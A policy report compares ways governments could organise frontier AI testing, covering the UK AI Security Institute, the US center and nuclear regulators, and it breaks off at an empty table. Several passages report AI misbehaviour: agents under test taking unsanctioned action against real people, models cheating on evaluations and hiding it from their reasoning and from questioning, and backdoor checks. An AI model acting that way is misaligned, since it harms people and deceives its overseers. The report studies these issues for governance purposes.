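# In-house, separate or contracted experts: how governments could organise the testing of frontier AI

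## What a state AI tester does, and three ways to organise one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, several governments have set up teams to test them. These teams mainly check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether it acts as its developer intends. Practitioners call these structured tests evaluations. An evaluation can measure what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work.

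A government needs specialists to test frontier AI. It can employ them inside the body that makes binding decisions, keep them in a separate organisation that advises that body, or pay a national laboratory to do the work. Nuclear safety regulators have used all three arrangements for decades, and AI policymakers can learn from their experience. To do so, policymakers first need to know what the specialists do.

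### One model's path through the tests

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in October 2024, is one of the fullest public accounts of the work. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Models have improved enormously since the paper came out, but the order of the steps it describes is still useful for understanding what the institute publishes now. Claude Mythos Preview, built by the American company Anthropic, is a convenient example to follow through these steps. UK AISI tested its cyber abilities in spring 2026.

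The tester first needs access to the model. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, AI companies agreed that governments should test models before release, and by the following February the AI Safety Institute had started doing so. The companies take part by choice. A September 2025 entry in *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's running list of its publications, refers to its "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. A tester may also want some of the safety filters switched off, permission to train the model further, and plenty of time before release, and the developer has to agree to each. Access is easier for models whose weights anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because the tester can run them itself.

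UK AISI also tests models that are already in use. In 2024 it suggested testing a model again whenever it gets a major update or new tools, or when outside researchers find a better way to get results from it.

The tester then chooses which threats to test for. The institute began with chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack, autonomous action, effects on society and the strength of safeguards, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists much the same areas. "Cyberattack" is too broad to test, so staff write a risk model, which describes how a particular sort of person could get from a particular AI capability to real harm. A novice criminal and an experienced hacking team need different help, so the tests should differ. For the novice, the institute suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between real novices and AI systems. It also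 warns that a detailed risk model often requires highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might take them.

Staff try to derive capability thresholds from the risk model. A threshold is a specific ability that points to severe risk and should trigger some action. Ideally the tester decides in advance which scores would count as crossing it, though in 2024 the institute said it was still working towards this.

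Somebody then has to build the tests, and more realistic tests tend to cost more. The cheapest are long sets of questions, which a second AI model marks using a rubric from subject experts. For cyber skills, UK AISI relies heavily on capture-the-flag tasks, in which an AI agent (a model with tools and a procedure for acting over many steps) has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is automatic because the agent either finds the flag or doesn't. Cyber ranges are larger tests in which the agent must combine steps into a whole attack on a simulated network. In red teaming, experts probe the model themselves, either following a planned scenario or pursuing an open-ended goal. Human uplift studies are the slowest option. They compare how well people do a task with the AI and with existing tools such as internet search.

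Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly. For example, staff can't responsibly have someone make a weapon to find out whether a model helps. They therefore test a stand-in task, and need evidence that the results are a fair guide to how much the model would help with the real task. They also need a baseline from humans or other models, because a score of, say, 60% means very little without one.

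A model's first attempt is often a poor guide to its full ability. Drawing out that ability, which evaluators call elicitation, can involve rewording the instructions, adjusting settings, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards, or wrapping it in software that gives it tools and lets it retry. Too little elicitation understates what a determined attacker could get from the model. Tuning the model on the same tasks used to score it can overstate its ability, so the AI Security Institute keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing. In mid-2026 the institute reported that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Test results therefore depend on the effort and computing power used, as well as on the model.

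The runs themselves have to fit a developer's release schedule. The institute's 2024 plan dealt with this by using three tiers:

- Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks once staff have checked and reported the results.
- If those suggest a worrying jump in ability, standard tests follow, with manual elicitation and some red teaming. These take another one to two weeks.
- A significant jump or a concerning result at the second tier leads to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks.

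The scheme has an obvious weak point, which the institute acknowledged. If the light tests miss something, nobody runs the heavier ones.

Running the tests can also be dangerous. UK AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to see what a malicious user could do with them. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AI agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Whoever runs such tests needs a facility that can contain the model, as well as people who can write good test questions.

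In its best-known result, from a cyber range, Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a business from start to finish, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Somebody then has to judge what such a result means, because that isn't clear from the score alone.

Testers first need to check whether the model did the task properly. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it. Cheating means completing a task by exploiting a flaw in the test or by using means the testers had not authorised. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often left no sign of it in their written reasoning. Testers therefore have to read the record of what the model did, which takes a lot of work for a long run.

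Even a clean run shows only that the model can beat that particular simulation. To judge what this means for a hospital or a power company, the evaluator has to return to the risk model and check which real obstacles the simulation left out. A test also can't show the extent of a model's ability once the model gets nearly everything right. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were scoring near 100% and starting to exceed the limits of the institute's cyber tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

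The last step is to advise or decide. UK AISI only advises, and the developer decides whether to release the model. The institute can tell a developer which attacks got past the safeguards and give ministers evidence on whether to intervene. It does not publish some results because they contain sensitive material. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute is not a regulator and does not intend its evaluations as a stamp of "safe" or "unsafe". In 2024, the institute thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

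### Four functions and three models

This work has four functions. *Developing the test* covers the risk model, the tasks and the thresholds. *Collecting evidence* covers access, elicitation and test runs. *Judging evidence* means working out whether the results are sound and how much risk they indicate. *Deciding* means using public authority to act on that judgement, for example by allowing a release, requiring stronger safeguards or leaving the developer alone.

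These tasks overlap a little. Elicitation happens while a test is being run, but it can take as much ingenuity as writing the test. Deciding is the most clearly separate task, because the law gives that power to a particular body, which is accountable for how it uses the power.

An integrated regulator employs its own technical experts and also takes the binding decisions. A separate technical body is legally distinct from the regulator and advises it under a standing mandate. A contracted national laboratory is a government-owned or government-sponsored laboratory that does technical work for a regulator or other agency under an agreement. In pure form, they divide the functions like this:

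| Function | Integrated regulator | Separate technical body | Contracted national laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the test | Regulator's own experts | Technical body | Laboratory, to the agency's specification |
| Collect evidence | Regulator's own experts | Technical body | Laboratory |
| Judge evidence | Regulator's own experts | Technical body gives an opinion; regulator weighs it | Laboratory reports findings; agency judges them |
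| Decide | Regulator | Regulator | Agency that placed the work |

The technical body and the laboratory are similar in the first two rows but differ in the third. The technical body has a recognised role in interpreting the evidence, while the laboratory, at least formally, delivers what the agency ordered.

### What the nuclear rules require

In nuclear regulation, a body that gives the regulator expert support is called a technical and scientific support organization (TSO). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that issues nuclear safety standards, defines a TSO in *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* (2018) as an organisation, or a unit within one, that a regulator or government has designated or otherwise recognised to give the regulator expertise and services on nuclear and radiation safety. An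 individual consultant does not count, and a TSO has to maintain its expertise over the long term.

An internal TSO is a dedicated unit of the regulator. The IAEA gives examples from the United States (at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC), Canada and Japan. The regulator can call on the unit without a tender or contract, and the staff already know the regulator's methods. But the unit has no competitors, so the IAEA cautions that it must take special care to keep its knowledge current. An external TSO is a separate legal entity that mainly serves the regulator and takes no direct part in its decisions. The IAEA found external TSOs in most European countries that have TSOs, including Belgium, Germany and France (which has since merged its TSO into the regulator), and in China and South Korea.

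In *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations as an Independent Layer of Defence-in-Depth* (2021), Uršič, Prošek and Cizelj counted 13 external TSOs and 3 internal ones in the IAEA's sample of 17, with one unclassified. The IAEA gathered the sample to illustrate the types, so the ratio is weak evidence of what countries prefer and no evidence of what works.

In these terms, the experts of an integrated regulator form an internal TSO, and a separate technical body is an external one. Contracted laboratories are harder to classify. A regulator may engage an external TSO by tender, so a laboratory with a standing role could qualify as one. But the IAEA lists government laboratories separately from dedicated support organisations in GSG-12, its guide to organising a regulator. It expects the laboratories to carry out experiments, analysis or verification. It expects the dedicated organisations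 to maintain a proven capability and provide support as needed, so the regulator pays them partly to be ready.

A regulator is responsible for its decisions wherever its experts work, even if their advice turns out to be wrong. It must obtain outside technical advice when necessary, but under the IAEA requirements this "shall not relieve the regulatory body of its assigned responsibilities".

That rule would achieve little if the regulator couldn't tell good advice from bad. The regulator therefore needs to be an "intelligent customer", meaning an organisation that keeps enough expertise to specify, judge and take responsibility for the work it buys. Under IAEA guidance, a regulator needs enough technical knowledge to spot a problem, decide whether it needs outside help, supervise that help, and evaluate and use the result. It should supervise the experts without steering them towards a preferred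 answer, and keep records that allow an auditor to trace the advice, including how differences of professional opinion were handled.

Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies the same idea to the companies that run nuclear sites. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) notes that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to a number of accidents and near misses in hazardous industries, including the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig explosion in 2010.

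For AI, an intelligent customer would need people who could read a report of that 32-step attack and ask how much computing power the agent got, which safeguards were off, whether anyone had checked the transcripts for cheating, and what would have stopped the attack on a real network. A generalist official could ask the same questions but would struggle to judge the answers. Whoever makes the decisions therefore needs some of the expertise, even if a laboratory does all the testing. This limits how much a government can save on staff by contracting the work out.

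Real systems rarely match one column of the table. The IAEA says internal TSOs commonly draw on outside laboratories and universities, and some external TSOs also hire outside experts. Slovenia's arrangement fits none of the columns. Uršič and colleagues report that the regulator accredits organisations to carry out independent safety assessments (17 in 2021), but the nuclear operator chooses one and pays for its work. At a 2023 workshop in Oslo, participants from 16 countries compared their experience of setting up TSOs. Sneve (2024), in *Setting up a National Technical and Scientific Support Organization for Nuclear Safety*, reports that no single organisational model worked in all circumstances, and that the split of skills between regulator and TSO depends on the country.

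A government setting up AI testing has to choose which functions the deciding body can hand to others. That body has to make the decision itself and do enough of the judging to make it an informed one. Others could develop the tests, collect the evidence and do the rest of the judging. Four considerations affect who should do this work: developers replace their models quickly, people who can test them are scarce, some of the information about threats is classified, and the findings have to be credibly independent of both the government and the companies.

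## Who tests frontier AI for governments now

The two best-known government testers of frontier AI are the UK AI Security Institute and a center in the US Commerce Department now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both employ their own researchers and test unreleased American models with the developers' agreement. Neither has the power to give companies orders. Several other countries have set up bodies with a similar purpose, but these sit within very different kinds of institutions.

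### Britain's institute

UK AISI grew out of a government taskforce in 2023. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham divided that department's work among other ministries. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, responsibility for AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet.

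AISI and the AI Taskforce both come under the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, within the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* says the Taskforce's job is to direct the national AI strategy and get the public sector to use more AI.

AISI has no founding statute and no legal existence apart from its department, so the prime minister could move it by announcement, and a successor could move it again or close it. But worrying test results now have a more direct route to the person who would have to deal with them.

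Two people lead the institute. Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete is a technology founder who has long advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute. Burnikell has been there from the start. He previously set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell* page. The titles put de Zoete in overall charge, but the institute introduced both men as its directors when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

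The AI Security Institute (AISI) does most of its testing itself, with more than 100 technical specialists. It also funds outside research, and puts its grant funding at over £15 million. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. They would like Inspect to become the industry standard, which would give AISI a lasting influence over how others test.

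AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the institute had tested more than 30 models from leading companies by April 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. In May the institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Narayan said in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the newest models were well ahead of that pace. By October the institute's scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

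These figures measure AISI's activity but not how often its findings led a developer to fix a model or delay a release, which would be the most useful thing to know about a tester with no powers.

AISI can certainly issue warnings. On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They stressed how uncertain they were, but believed that AI's abilities could exceed people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

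### Seventeen days without access

AISI's lack of legal power over companies did it little visible harm for nearly three years, because the leading companies cooperated. In September 2026, the US government intervened.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which summarises reporting first published by Politico. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, and said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

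The administration then reversed its decision, as The Straits Times reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Also on 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that ministers had been working with the companies and the US government to retain pre-release access, and that AISI was again evaluating the latest models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan, 2026).

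A seventeen-day gap is longer than AISI allows for its first tier of light tests, so it could use up all the time the institute has before a release.

The episode also showed that AISI needs the goodwill of both the developer and the US government for each American model. Parliament could, for example, make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop the US government from asking an American company to wait.

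Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of private AI testers and do more research on problems such as how to verify what an AI developer is doing. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. Their proposals might make AISI more useful to the country, but they would not replace pre-deployment testing, which lets testers examine a model while there is still time to change it.

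### Whether Britain plans a statute

The government has previously promised to put AISI on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. It did so in its reply to a parliamentary committee's report on AI governance, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's *voluntary* collaboration with developers, so the law might have secured the institute's existence without giving it the power to demand access to a model.

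In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister replied in *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025) that existing expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point where people use them. In April 2026 Narayan repeated the argument for overseeing AI at the point of use.

By October ministers sounded more willing to legislate. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and gave AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards. According to a statement to Parliament the same day, ministers were considering additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for instance on identifying and reporting near misses. The bill, which was already in the House of Lords, protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan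 planned to consult the operators who would have to deliver the changes, so the new duties would presumably fall on them and not on AI developers.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want to go further. Their *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee values AISI's work but notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to new models before their release, or that any action will follow when it and a company disagree about safety.

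Two of its ten gaps are easy to confuse: the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, and the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. Access powers would better equip AISI to test models, while a power to halt deployment would create a regulator, whether inside AISI or elsewhere.

On 30 November Burnham set out four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. Independent verification would mean outside experts checking whether developers manage risks well, perhaps from inside the companies. He offered the principles as the start of a conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A committee has called for a statute for AISI, but the government has not yet announced one.

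### The American center

The US tester began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change seems to date from the summer of 2026. The center still called itself CAISI when it assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, but its parent agency's careers page, updated on 30 September, uses the new name.

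That parent is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISSI is a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* traces its role to two executive-branch decisions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick designated it as the industry's main point of contact for testing, and President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, from measurement science to national security evaluations. NIST says those tasks still stand under the new name. A later administration could rewrite them about as easily as Burnham moved AISI.

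The first renaming dropped the word "safety", and the current mandate focuses mostly on security and competition. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones and looks for backdoors and other hidden behavior in models from countries the US regards as adversaries.

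CAISI also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. AISI's description of its own work includes no similar task.

CAISI builds and runs many tests itself. It has separate teams for cyber, for chemical and biological risks, and for the security of AI agents. A frontier assessment team works with the companies on pre-deployment tests and builds systems for running large evaluations quickly. CAISI turns to the rest of government for other expertise. Its mandate requires it to develop and conduct evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

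CAISI depends on agreements with developers to test their unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so most of the leading American developers are now covered. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the new agreements build on earlier voluntary ones, which were renegotiated to support the AI Action Plan.

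The agreements cover testing for national security risks before the companies deploy a model. The companies and the center exchange information, and the center can study versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

The agreements also allow tests in classified environments. CAISI's mandate gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so other agencies are presumably involved in the classified work. An executive order of June 2026 has since set up a classified threshold for models with strong cyber abilities.

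Nothing in Nextgov/FCW's account suggests that CAISI can delay or block a release. This apparent lack of power may be part of the center's appeal to industry. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the agreements and called the center the right place to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis".

CAISI did not need such an agreement to evaluate DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Before the May announcement, it had concluded that the model fell short on accuracy, security and cost efficiency.

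CAISSI's access is formally as voluntary as AISI's, but CAISSI has the stronger position in practice because it belongs to the government that has authority over most of the companies. Under September's request to withhold models from Britain, American testers would get access first.

### Other hosts

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Some governments placed theirs outside the ministries. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. Singapore gave the role to an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University. These hosts already have researchers and office space, so a new institute can start work quickly. But a university or research laboratory is poorly suited to holding the power to ban a product, and a government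 that wanted such a power would probably have to give it to another body.

Canada set up its institute within the federal industry department, but research goes through the National Research Council, which runs public laboratories, and CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics. France started its institute, INESIA, in 2025 to coordinate existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal body.

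### Twenty jurisdictions, few powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) examines the laws and policies of governments outside the two AI superpowers. It defines a "middle power" as a jurisdiction that has some influence over how AI is used but hosts no developer of frontier models. To identify frontier developers, it uses published estimates of training compute and the definition in a California law, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. France and Canada were borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both companies fell below the threshold. The twenty jurisdictions include the European Union but not the United States, so the study does not cover CAISI.

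The team read laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft legislation, and recorded individual provisions instead of giving each country an overall mark. They sorted these into four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating and verifying models, setting prohibitions and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when they had confirmed that a country had no provision. People who knew particular jurisdictions helped check the results.

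On paper, governments have been busy:

- Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have something in all four.
- Only five have more than one provision in every area.
- Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI.
- Four in five of the bodies responsible have mandates older than general-purpose AI.

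Schwab and colleagues found that governments had built the capacity to observe models but had not imposed duties on the companies that make them. Almost every evaluation body in the sample had no power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, whose AI Office enforces binding rules on developers, no jurisdiction in the study required developers to have their models evaluated.

The percentages need some care because counting provisions gives a minor clause the same weight as a major one. The paper is also a working draft, with data only up to 30 July 2026. The finding about evaluators is more reliable because it depends on whether a body has a legal power, not on how many clauses mention that power.

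It is harder to say why so many governments stopped at observation. One explanation is that they have little choice. The writer Anton Leicht, whose view Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that international agreements can't bind an unwilling US government and that middle powers should concentrate on how people deploy AI. On that view, giving a small country's institute more powers would achieve little, because the companies are out of its reach. Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that countries can close gaps in their own rules without waiting for a treaty. AISI's experience in September gives Leicht's argument some support on access to unreleased models, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a country could restrict a model that a company wants to sell there.

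### Technical bodies without a regulator

None of these testers exactly matches any of the three models from nuclear safety. AISI and CAISI develop tests, collect evidence and do much of the judging, as a separate technical body does. But neither is legally separate from its department, and neither has a regulator of frontier models to advise. The institutes in South Korea and Singapore are closer in form to a separate technical body, because their hosts are separate from the ministries. Canada's use of the National Research Council partly resembles contracting a national laboratory. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, because it belongs to a body that can enforce rules on developers.

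British ministers want existing regulators to oversee AI where people use it, so they could argue that AISI does have regulators to support. AISI's findings may well help a regulator of hospitals or power companies, but such a regulator oversees those organisations and has no say over whether a developer releases a model.

The lack of a regulator affects the testing as well as what happens afterwards. A nuclear regulator makes decisions such as whether to license a reactor, and can ask its technical experts questions that bear on them. It also has to settle how much risk is acceptable. AISI has no regulator to ask it such questions, so it has to work out for itself which results would be alarming, or agree this with ministers and companies as it goes along. The first of ten gaps listed by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is that Britain has not defined which harms and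 levels of risk are acceptable. The committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament should make this choice. AISI's scientists can measure how close a model is to a limit only after somebody with public authority has set it.

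## The case for a regulator with its own experts

One argument for putting the experts inside a regulator is that the regulator has to answer for its decisions. Suppose it allows a company to release a model, and someone then uses the model to help attack a hospital. Ministers and the public will ask the regulator why it thought the model was safe. The regulator will struggle to answer if the only people who understood the tests work somewhere else.

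Supporters of this arrangement also object that developers can ignore experts who only advise. UK AISI can tell a developer that its safeguards are weak, but the developer can still release the model. Ignoring the same experts would be harder if they worked for a regulator that could refuse permission for the release.

An integrated regulator would have to decide how much risk to accept, which no regulator has done for AISI. Having its own testers would help, because it could ask them whether anyone can measure the limit it has in mind.

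### Two plans for a British AI regulator

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, wants to give AISI these powers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes making the institute an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. They would have to submit plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut down a system that proved too dangerous.
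- Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence if they could run more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, which takes only about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips. They would have to keep track of their hardware and check who their customers were.
- Companies building on a licensed model would need an application licence. Approval would be automatic unless they made the model significantly more capable.

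ControlAI would also ban some abilities, even in models too small to need a licence. No system would be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, break out of its designated environment or improve other AI systems. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut a model down.

The ban on AI improving AI would severely test a new regulator. AISI's directors told the prime minister in November 2026 that companies were already using AI to build their next models. The regulator would have to stop something the leading developers do every day, or define "improve" so narrowly that the ban meant little. Either way, it would need people who understand how developers train models.

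Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) propose a more flexible regulator in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a chapter written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The regulator would be "principles-based", meaning its rules would state what a developer has to achieve and let the developer choose how. Developers would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give regulators and users relevant information about their systems.

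Ritchie and colleagues give two reasons for regulating developers as well as the people who use AI. Developers, unlike their customers, can change a model's training data or teach it to refuse harmful requests. Much of the economy may also come to depend on a handful of models, so a flaw in one could disrupt many parts of it at once. Governments regulate the largest banks directly for a similar reason.

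The plans differ in how many companies they would cover. Ritchie and colleagues suggest starting at 10²⁶ operations, ten times ControlAI's threshold, or including any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. A fixed threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. A threshold that rises with the largest model would keep the number of companies small, but it could exclude a smaller model with a dangerous ability. Ritchie and colleagues accept that the regulator would need to adjust the threshold and consider other factors, such as what a model can do.

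They also disagree about AISI. ControlAI would turn it into the regulator, while Ritchie and colleagues think the best option might be to keep it separate, like Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and have it inform a new regulator. Their chapter therefore only partly supports the integrated model. They want the regulator to have "significant expertise" and enforcement powers, but don't insist that it run all the tests.

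The flexible plan may need expert staff even more than the strict one does. An official can check whether a training run passed 10²⁵ operations with simple arithmetic, but has to understand the developer's evidence to judge whether a risk is intolerable. British nuclear regulation has relied on this kind of expert judgement for decades.

### How Britain's nuclear inspectors judge a safety case

ONR regulates safety and security at 36 licensed nuclear sites. Unlike AISI, it has its own statute and reports to Parliament.

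British nuclear law mostly sets goals. The main goal is to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the operator must take a precaution unless the cost and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Each site also has a licence with standard conditions on matters such as training, emergency plans and changes to the plant. Many require the operator to make "adequate arrangements" without specifying them. The operator proposes the arrangements, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether they are good enough.

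The operator makes its argument in a safety case, a body of documents that explains what could go wrong at the plant, what prevents it and what evidence supports those claims. ONR's specialists then assess the parts where a mistake would matter most, rather than repeating every calculation. They compare those parts with ONR's published assessment principles, question the operator and sometimes ask for independent analysis. They write up their judgement, and ONR decides whether the operator may go ahead.

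One recent decision concerned the nuclear power station at Hartlepool, in north-east England, whose reactor cores are built from graphite bricks that lose weight as they age. The operator, EDF, updated its safety case to deal with this. According to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), a targeted assessment gave ONR enough confidence to lift a "hold point", a stage the operator can't pass without ONR's agreement. The station could then raise the limit on how much it uses the core, and run for longer.

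ONR was much less happy with how people were running the station. Both reactors had been shut down for a long period, and the number of reportable events was rising. In the same year, ONR moved Hartlepool to "significantly enhanced" attention, the highest of its three levels. A good argument about graphite doesn't guarantee that the site is well run, so inspectors have to visit the site as well as read the documents.

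ONR's inspectors are specialists, and it expects every nuclear safety inspector to have a degree or an equivalent qualification in a relevant technical subject. ONR's *Help shape the safe future of the UK’s nuclear industry*, which advertised for specialists in human factors (the study of how people and technology work together), described the job as assessing complex submissions, making judgements on the evidence, writing concise reports and inspecting sites. The same person therefore assesses the written argument and visits the site.

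An AI regulator built on these lines would probably run fewer of its own tests than AISI does. The developer would have to run most of the evaluations and use the results to argue that its model was safe enough to release. The regulator's staff would look for weak points in the argument and repeat the tests that mattered most.

This would save the regulator some work, but its staff would need to be at least as good, because finding the flaw in somebody else's argument is often harder than running a standard test. The comparison is also limited because nuclear inspectors can draw on decades of data about how steel and graphite behave, while AI evaluators have nothing comparable. Hiring good inspectors would not by itself fill that gap in the science.

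### What ONR buys from outside

ONR doesn't try to employ every specialist it might need. In its *New Technical Services Framework* (2022), ONR said it bought outside help to add capacity as its workload grew and to get niche skills it did not have in-house. An outside expert might, for example, assess a technical question that an inspector has to decide.

ONR buys most of this help through its Technical Support Framework, also called the Technical Services Framework, which is a list of firms it has already vetted. The framework covers specialist subjects including structural integrity, radioactive waste and cyber security, according to ONR's *Technical Services Framework*.

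In 2022 ONR chose suppliers for its technical support framework by first checking whether firms were suitable and then inviting those that passed to submit full tenders. Nine firms applied, two failed the first stage, and the other seven all won a place, according to ONR's (2026) response to a freedom of information request. World Nuclear News' *UK regulator appoints technical support providers* reports that the previous framework had 28 suppliers and that ONR assessed bidders' behaviour as well as their technical ability. Other firms could still take part by working through one of the seven.

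That framework ended in October 2026. ONR (2026) chose nine firms for the replacement framework, due to start on 1 November, through an open competition with 80% of the marks for quality and 20% for price. Seven of the nine, including all the main suppliers, were on the old list. The new framework has a separate category for digital technology and cyber security. It can run for eight years, but ONR may reopen it after the third and sixth years, when a newcomer with a better bid can displace an existing supplier.

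To award a task, ONR can ask the firms in a category for expressions of interest, request a quote, or hold a mini-competition. It must hold a mini-competition if it expects the work to cost more than £150,000 before VAT. It also buys some help through separate tenders.

In a tender for advice on the graphite in Britain's ageing reactors, ONR required people who already knew how the graphite behaves, how to model it and how the regulation works. They needed security clearance and had to be useful from the start of the contract. ONR's own staff have to know a good deal about graphite to write a specification like this, and even more to judge the answer.

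The firms that know most about reactors tend to work for the companies that build and run them, which can create a conflict of interest when a regulator hires them too. A firm that helped design part of a plant might later advise the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on whether the design is safe. ONR's tender record lists a conflict-of-interest document but marks it "Not published", so outsiders can't see how ONR handles such cases. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty with private evaluators, whose customers often include AI developers.

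The contractor supplies advice or analysis, but ONR's inspector decides how much weight to give it. ONR answers for the decision, as the IAEA requires.

In 2025/26, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) received £98.5 million of its £105.5 million income, or about 93%, from nuclear companies, and most of the rest from government grants. ONR recovers the cost of its regulatory work from the companies, so they ultimately pay for most of its contractors too. An AI regulator could charge developers in the same way, and the charges would be very small relative to a large developer's budget.

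The framework is small beside the inspectorate that uses it. ONR had an average of 658 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025/26, a figure that includes finance, IT and policy staff as well as inspectors. The annual report gives these costs, in millions of pounds:

| | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
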